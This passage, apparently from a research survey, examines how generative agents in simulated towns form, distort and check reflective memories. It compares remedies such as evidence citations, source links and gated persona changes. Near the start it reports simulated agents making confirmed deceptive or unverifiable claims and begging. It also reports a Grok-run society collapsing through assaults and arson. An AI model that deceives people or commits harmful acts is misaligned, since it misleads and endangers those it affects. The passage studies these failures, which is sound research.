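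In some of the false alarms, the classifier mistook accurate reports of thefts and fires for inventions. A model that checks diaries for embellishments could make the same mistake with any event that sounds unlikely. Better classifiers won't help with about a fifth of the flagged statements (last column of the table), which made claims that no record could confirm or refute, not even a complete log of the simulation.

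The Gemini world shows the difference between these two kinds of check. It had the "shared hallucination" but only five confirmed deceptions, and half of its flagged statements were unverifiable. A story about the town's hidden meaning doesn't contradict any ledger, so counting only claims that do would make the agents look fairly honest.

Other agents can also remember these false statements as hearsay, and a listener may then reflect that a neighbour is poor or that the economy is failing. Akkil and colleagues did not trace the false claims into the listeners' diaries, though their database records every memory an agent writes. Following the 18 begging messages from sender to listener would be a practical way to test whether listeners come to believe what they hear.

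### More agents

An agent's reflection hierarchy doesn't get deeper just because the population is larger. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes AgentSociety as a simulation with over 10,000 agents. If each agent reflected three times in one day, there would be over 30,000 rounds of reflection, but no agent would have more than three rounds to build on. A simulation of only five agents that runs for a year can produce much longer chains of reflection.

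The number of neighbours can indirectly affect how often an agent reflects. An agent in a crowded square perceives more, so it reaches Smallville's threshold for reflection sooner. But adding 1,000 residents across town, where Klaus can't see them, doesn't make him reflect more often.

In a larger society, news can also pass through more agents before it reaches someone. Two features of Emergence World could spread news faster. A reporter model publishes a newspaper at the end of each day, so one mistaken article could mislead the whole town at once. Residents in the same place can also share memories directly, and unless the copy keeps its source, the recipient could later treat another agent's experience as its own.

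A larger society may also help to correct errors. If ten agents saw what happened at the town hall, one who remembers it wrongly can ask the other nine. This works only when the witnesses formed their memories independently, because ten agents who read the same newspaper article provide little more evidence than one.

### Separating reflection from other causes

Emergence World is a good test of whether simulated societies develop differently because of what their agents remember and conclude. Its four single-model worlds had the same roles, rules, tools, memory systems and starting conditions, and differed only in the underlying model.

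All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini worlds, but everyone died in the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds. The Grok society collapsed within four days, after a series of assaults and arson attacks. The researchers ran each version several times and saw the same general pattern, although the published figures come from one run of each. This is strong evidence that the model affected the outcome. A slow accumulation of mistaken reflections is also an unlikely explanation for the Grok collapse, because it happened so quickly.

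All the worlds had diaries, so the comparison can't show whether they mattered. Perhaps the Gemini agents' stories survived only because the agents kept writing them down. To find out, researchers would need to rerun the Gemini world with its diaries and compressed summaries switched off.

The base model can also determine how well an agent enacts its persona. One resident, Anchor, is a "conflict mediator" instructed to create productive conflict and force hard decisions. All agents also have instructions not to vote for everything. Yet in the Claude world, 98 percent of 332 votes were in favour. In the Gemini world, with the same Anchor and instructions, between 55 and 85 percent were.

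Agents may have argued about the proposals before voting, and the totals don't show whether they disagreed more at the beginning. The votes are therefore evidence that a model can suppress a persona, but not that the persona drifted. Crime counts wouldn't measure drift any better, because Anchor's role recommends "physical confrontations", and if he punches someone he may be following his persona.

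Akkil and colleagues use the mixed world to argue that an agent's neighbours affect its behaviour, an effect they call normative drift. Violations made up 4.6 percent of actions by Grok agents in their own world but 0.4 percent in the mixed one. However, Grok played all ten characters in its own world and only three in the mixed one, and Anchor was not among the three. The mixed society also lasted longer. A cleaner comparison would follow one character that Grok played in both worlds, such as Blackbox, the intelligence specialist.

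The evidence that other agents were a bad influence on Claude is even weaker. Claude's agents committed no violations in their own world and three in the mixed one, out of 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, committed all three, and Kade's role is to take risks that others avoid.

A planner can also produce what looks like a change in character. Fan and colleagues tested three versions of AIvilization's planner, each with 80 agents and the same mix of starting personalities. The agents had to manufacture high-technology goods while staying healthy. Agents with the full planner reached an average education score of 20.9. The average was 6.4 without the step that divides a goal into parallel branches, and 4.1 without the step that breaks a goal into smaller objectives. The difference came from how the program organized the agents' plans, though an observer might describe the first group as more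 studious.

Two ten-week runs of Luo's port had the same settings, except that agents planned one solo activity a day in the first and one for each of four daily periods in the second. In the first run, 57.6 percent of the usable descriptions of solo activities repeated an earlier one word for word, compared with 10.1 percent in the second. Each setting was run only once, and the second run had many more activities to vary, but the schedule may well explain much of the repetition, which a researcher who saw only the first run might have attributed to the agents' memories.

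The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. In Luo's early tests, the agents answered the same review questions every week, and their reflections turned into exact repeats after three to five weeks. Luo then randomized the questions and saw no more repeats in later short tests. This suggests the fixed questions contributed to the repetition. It doesn't show that the agents were learning more, because different questions would produce different wording even if the conclusions stayed the same.

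Chance alone can make the same agent develop differently from run to run. The three long runs of the port used the same model, characters and settings. By week 40, Aaron Whitfield's summaries concerned guilt about his family and a deadline in one run, avoiding things by writing in another, and a promised visit in the third. If the three runs had used different memory systems, these differences would have looked like convincing evidence that the memory systems caused them.

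In AIvilization, human users are another possible cause of changes in an agent's portrait. They can set its long-term goal, give it short commands and chat with it, and all three can eventually affect the portrait. Fan and colleagues found larger short-term changes in agents whose users steered them more. This is an association from the public version, where users decide when to intervene. A user might steer an agent more because it has just changed jobs, and the new job might have caused the change.

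A sample profile from AIvilization shows a loner who moves towards trusting a team. This could be believable character development if he had good experiences with his colleagues. Or the model may have pushed him towards cooperation, as it seems to do with many unfriendly personas. It's also possible that his user told him to work with others, and the program recorded the successful results and later turned them into a habit. In that case, the profile would present the user's wishes as the agent's own values. The profile alone can't show which explanation is right, but logs of the user's commands and the agent's encounters could.

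Only one year-long run removed a memory layer, and it leaves the main question open. Luo ran the port for 52 weeks without the weekly summaries and milestones. No agents died, and their final mental health was between 74 and 98, compared with 70 to 100 in the runs with summaries. Luo notes that this confirms only that the memory system produces the summaries. The health scores are also a poor way to find out what a year of memories does, because they look the same with and without those memories.

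A better comparison is now practical. A 52-week run of the port takes 33 to 40 hours on one graphics card, so five runs with summaries and five without would take about two to two and a half weeks. Researchers could give both groups the same scripted events, then ask factual questions about those events and questions about each agent's character at the end. The results might not carry over to a model as large as Agentopia's, but repeated runs would show whether the summaries make more difference than chance.

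## Ways to keep reflections tied to evidence

In Smallville, the language model must cite the memories behind each reflection, but Park and colleagues describe no step that checks whether those memories support it. The program could store "Klaus Mueller dislikes his neighbours" with pointers to four observations of him reading, and retrieval would treat it like any other reflection. A researcher can still use the pointers to check reflections by hand.

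### Checking one reflection by hand

Suppose Maria Lopez's memory stream contains the invented reflection "Wolfgang Schulz is unreliable", which cites these four memories:

| Number | Memory | Cites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Wolfgang arrives late for Monday's study session | – |
| 19 | Klaus tells Maria that Wolfgang still has his book | – |
| 20 | Klaus tells Maria that he has asked for the book twice | – |
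| 31 | Reflection: Wolfgang doesn't respect other people's time | 12, 19 |

To expand the tree, the researcher replaces reflection 31 with the two observations it cites. The list now has five entries but only three distinct observations. Two of these come from one conversation about a book, so the reflection is based on two incidents, and Maria witnessed only one of them.

Next, the researcher looks for counterexamples. A search for "Wolfgang is unreliable" probably won't find them, because it tends to return memories of lateness and broken promises. A search for times when Wolfgang was punctual or kept his word shows that he arrived on time on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday.

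The evidence now supports only a narrower claim: "Wolfgang was late for one of four study sessions, and Klaus says he has been slow to return a book." This is more accurate but less useful, since Maria can no longer use it to predict what he will do. The researcher also has to correct reflection 31, which has the same weakness, and any other reflection that cites it.

Checking every reflection this way would be slow. If 25 agents each reflect two or three times a day and produce five insights each time, there are 250 to 375 insights to check per day. Several newer systems therefore build parts of the check into the simulation.

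### Evidence rules in simulated cities

*CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) simulated 1,000 residents of Tokyo with a reflection step much like Smallville's. At the end of each day, questions about an agent's habits, preferences and beliefs prompt the model to draw up to five insights, each with numbered evidence. One example insight, that the agent prefers evening study sessions, cites four memories.

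Asking for "up to five" insights lets the model write fewer when the evidence is thin, but the questions are still worded as if there were patterns to find. As in Smallville, earlier reflections count as evidence, and the program stores every insight without checking it. Bougie and Watanabe tested the system by removing five other components one at a time, but they never removed reflection or its citations, so their results don't show whether citing evidence made the insights more accurate.

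CitySim is more careful with opinions about places, which it stores as numbers from 0 to 1 along with a measure of uncertainty. Each visit moves the opinion towards the new experience, by less as the uncertainty falls:

new opinion = old opinion + K · (new experience − old opinion)

With CitySim's settings, K is 0.56 on the first visit, 0.36 on the second and 0.26 on the third. If an agent starts with a neutral opinion of a cafe (0.5), has a terrible first visit (0) and then has two good ones (0.8 each), its opinion falls to 0.22, then rises to 0.43 and 0.53. The bad first visit counts no more toward the final opinion than either of the later ones.

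Opinions also move 3 percent of the way back to neutral each day, so an agent's bad opinion of a cafe halves in about 23 days without a visit, and the agent may eventually try the cafe again. (The example above leaves this out.) Written reflections don't fade this way, and "the cafe is terrible" doesn't show whether it is based on one visit or twenty.

In a later system, Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026), in *CityReal*, added stricter rules for written reflections. Each entry has four parts: the context in which a tendency applies, the tendency, the supporting evidence and what it implies for future behaviour. An invented entry for Klaus might look like this:

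| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Context | The week before a deadline |
| Tendency | Klaus works late in the library |
| Evidence | Monday and Tuesday evenings |
| Implication | Arrange dinners for after the deadline |

The context field addresses overgeneralization by requiring the model to state when the tendency applies. The model can still write "always", but a reader can see that the condition is missing.

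In Bougie and colleagues' system, the model proposes up to four reflections each evening after reading a summary of the day, up to 24 of the day's memories and the eight most relevant older reflections. If a proposal agrees with an older reflection, the program merges it into that entry. The program adds at most three new entries a day, for distinct recurring patterns, and a proposal with limited evidence doesn't get its own entry. They don't define how much evidence is enough.

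These rules could favour existing beliefs. If Klaus's memory already contains "works late", one more late evening can strengthen that entry, but one early evening may be too little evidence for a new one. The published rules also don't cover proposed entries that contradict existing ones. This possible bias is inferred from the procedure, and Bougie and colleagues did not test for it.

One test removed the whole reflection module from 3,000 agents. GPT-5 rated their human-likeness on a five-point scale, and scores fell from 4.56 to 3.95 for daily activities and from 4.41 to 3.88 for reactions to events. This result supports including reflection, but not any particular rule about evidence. A fairer test of those rules would keep reflection and let agents store every proposal.

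The rules don't appear to be expensive. Bougie and colleagues estimate that one simulated day for 1,000 agents costs $6.76 in CityReal, $5.51 in CitySim and $23.60 with Smallville's design. The estimates cover whole systems, so they don't give the cost of reflection alone.

### Opening the original record

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a stored reflection as an independent entry, separate from the noise of the experience behind it. This makes a lesson easier to reuse, but an agent that sees only the lesson can't check it against that experience.

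*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that lets agents open the original record behind a lesson. Each lesson links to a summary of why an earlier attempt succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of that attempt. The model writes at most three lessons per attempt and never edits or deletes them.

The agent receives all the lessons at the start of a new task. Its prompt includes an instruction to open the source when a lesson lacks necessary details, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, or when an action fails.

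Lee and colleagues compared this with the same lessons without links on eight sets of tasks, including household games, science experiments, *Minecraft* crafting and customer service. The table's last column covers tasks that the agent solved in at least two of three original attempts without memory.

| Memory | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
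| None | 79.5 | 9.7% when tried again |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The top row shows that the agent sometimes fails a familiar task by chance, so a failure doesn't prove that a lesson misled it. The links still helped on both measures, and in a smaller test with another model they raised the average score from 90.9 to 92.7.

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source records, but the linked version also included instructions to consult them. In the text-based games, agents with links did better even in runs where they never opened a record, and reported using fewer lessons. The instructions may have made them more selective about which lessons they used. Or they may have left the records closed mostly when a task was going well.

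A language model examined failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It attributed 26 failures with lessons only, and 13 with links, to a lesson that was wrong or applied in the wrong situation. In an example from ExpeL, an agent stopped too early because it followed a lesson that a household task was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp. The record behind the lesson contradicted it. Reading that record could have prevented the mistake, but a citation alone would have made the lesson look well supported.

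Reading records only when necessary keeps the cost down. Agents opened them in 22 percent of runs on easy game tasks and 44 percent on hard ones, and WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as using the lessons alone.

Its advantage over the lessons-only version was largest, at 10.4 points, in runs where agents opened a record after a problem, such as a blocked action or a doubt about a lesson. The advantage was 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. This might limit its value in a town, where an agent seldom gets an error message when it misjudges a neighbour. A town version would need other triggers, such as friendly behaviour from someone the agent considers hostile.

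### Limits on rewriting

WikiTrace never rewrites its lessons, which fits the puzzle experiments, where agents did best with raw episodes. Du calls the gradual loss of rare details through repeated compression "summarization drift." In Du's example, an assistant repeatedly summarizes a week of work. A first-day instruction never to access the production database directly appears in the first summary but is gone by the third. Du recommends keeping full records in a separate store alongside the summaries.

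An agent must also be able to retrieve those records. When CityReal's agents make decisions, the program retrieves at most five events, all from the past 24 hours. An older event can influence a decision only through a reflection or a stored opinion, even if its record still exists.

Another way to limit damage is to consolidate only when the evidence warrants it. Smallville's agents start reflecting when enough important events have accumulated, whether or not those events support a general conclusion. Li's AutoPersonas system, described in *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026), instead separates the fast recording of events from the slower accumulation of evidence. A character can then change in response to repeated weak signals without changing after every event.

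The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to record a false habit or miss a real one. Suppose Klaus works late one evening in five, independently from day to day. A program that records a habit after two late evenings in a week would wrongly do so in 42 percent of weeks. Requiring four late evenings lowers this to 3 percent. But if Klaus works late three evenings in five, the program would miss his habit in 29 percent of weeks under the stricter rule, compared with 2 percent under the looser one.

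A system can also test a memory before storing it, as Chen and colleagues did in their game environments. Lee and colleagues describe two similar designs. SkillOpt accepts a change to an agent's skills only after testing it on separate tasks, and PREPING checks artificial practice runs before saving them.

In a simulated town, a researcher could test a reflection about an agent's habits by using it to predict new events, such as whether Klaus will be at the library on Thursday night. Klaus should not see the reflection during the test, because it might lead him to go there.

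### Protecting a persona without freezing it

The simplest way to protect a persona is to put a fixed description of it in every prompt. MicroVerse did this with each agent's original profile, but its agents could still rewrite a second copy. A fully fixed persona avoids such rewrites, but it also prevents the character from changing after experiences that ought to change it.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergi-PersonaOS*, propose rules for when a persona may change. The system keeps a character's lasting beliefs separate from its current state, so a bad afternoon can affect its mood without altering its personality. Changes to the beliefs require different evidence depending on what they concern:

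| Part of the persona | Example | Evidence needed for a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traits | Extraversion | Persistent behaviour across time and different situations |
| Needs, values, goals and strategies | How to handle family conflict | A connection to accumulated outcomes |
| Life story | An important responsibility | A key experience with lasting meaning for the character |

Working well with one classmate, for example, could justify a new approach to that classmate but not a higher score for extraversion.

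The review resembles the check on Maria's reflection. The system looks for counterevidence, counts repeated summaries of an event only once and narrows the proposed change to the situations covered by the evidence. It then runs two copies of the character, one with the old persona and one with the new, through the same test situations, only some of which should trigger the new behaviour. The system doesn't save the test conversations as experiences, so they can't become evidence for another change.

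Fu and colleagues tested the system on the main character of the television series *Young Sheldon*. His starting persona came from the first season, and the model reviewed it after each of the next six. Two episodes in the third season suggested that he had started to accept family restrictions temporarily instead of arguing. Both had other possible explanations, such as fear of his mother's authority, so the system limited the change to his persona to situations where his family intervened or withdrew support.

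In situations that tested that change, the average score for showing the new behaviour rose from 0.43 to 0.96 out of 1. This shows that the character followed his revised description, but not that the description was right. Over all six seasons, the average gain was 0.23.

On general ratings of his replies, the full system scored 4.48 out of 5, and a version with the first-season persona and no later memories scored 4.45. The fixed persona was therefore almost as good for ordinary replies in this test, although the average may hide differences in the few scenes where the character should have changed.

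All six reviews resulted in a change, so the test doesn't show whether the system would leave the persona unchanged when the evidence was weak. Separately generated reference decisions agreed with all six changes, but this is weak evidence that the changes were correct, because the same underlying model produced the persona, reviews, reference decisions and ratings.

The test also roughly indicates how often reflections go beyond their evidence. The researchers rated at most 48 episodes, and the evaluator lowered the reflection score in ten of them (at least a fifth), mainly because the model had inferred a general pattern from one event or attributed unsupported motives to the character. The system kept these interpretations as competing explanations for the next review instead of accepting them immediately.

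*Verification-Gated Persona State Transitions* (2026), cited by Fu and colleagues, separates a fast-changing memory of events from a slower-changing persona. New events can enter memory immediately, but a change to the persona has to pass verification.

### Trade-offs between the remedies

The remedies with the best evidence have not been tested where generative agents live. This table compares the main tests:

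| Remedy | Test setting | What the comparison isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CitySim's numbered citations | Simulated city | Nothing about citations or reflection |
| CityReal's entry rules | Simulated city | Reflection as a whole, not the rules |
| WikiTrace's source links | Games and software tasks | Links plus instructions to use them |
| Testing reflections before storage | Game environments | Different kinds of test |
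| Emergi-PersonaOS's gated changes | One television character | Old and revised personas; no society |

Most automatic checks use a language model, often the same one that wrote the reflection. If the model tends to infer a habit from one late evening, it may also approve that inference when checking it. WikiTrace also uses one model to write and check lessons, but each game or task provides its own score. To assess personality, researchers often rely on another model's ratings.

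A correction can look more effective than it is when the system that makes it also scores it. *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (2026) reports gains of 16 to 84 percent from detecting and correcting persona drift, but the scores come from the system's own automated critic. Using a different judge helps somewhat. Bougie and colleagues repeated one comparison of daily routines with Gemini-3.5 instead of GPT as the judge, and CityReal still came first. However, both judges assessed how human the routines seemed, not whether the reflections were true.

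A link shows where a claim came from, but the source may be wrong. CityReal's agents sometimes invented details when they rated new or little-known places. If an agent concludes that a restaurant is good for studying, the link might lead to the agent's own rating of the restaurant as quiet, which nothing in the simulation supports. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in WikiTrace, whose explanation of why an attempt failed may be a mistaken guess.

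Keeping raw records avoids some losses, but the archive keeps growing and relevant records get harder to find. CityReal runs in five-minute steps, so an agent that recorded one event per step would have more than 17,000 records after two months. Luo and colleagues also cite research in which unlimited memory growth harmed agents because errors spread.

The archive of lessons grows too. WikiTrace puts every lesson into the prompt, which is practical with the 38 to 54 earlier attempts used for each benchmark, since these could produce at most 162 lessons. A Smallville agent that stored 15 reflections a day would exceed that number on its eleventh day, and the program would again have to choose which reflections to include in the prompt.

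CityReal limits each agent to 100 reflections. An agent that adds three a day could reach that limit in just over a month, after which the program summarizes older or redundant entries. This keeps the memory small but brings back the repeated rewriting that the other remedies are meant to avoid.

Strict rules can also stop an agent from learning. A rule that requires repeated evidence protects Isabella from overreacting to one rude remark, but it would also keep her from changing her opinion of a trusted friend who steals from her, when one theft should be enough. Fu and colleagues allow a single major event to justify a lasting change, though a model still has to identify which events are major.
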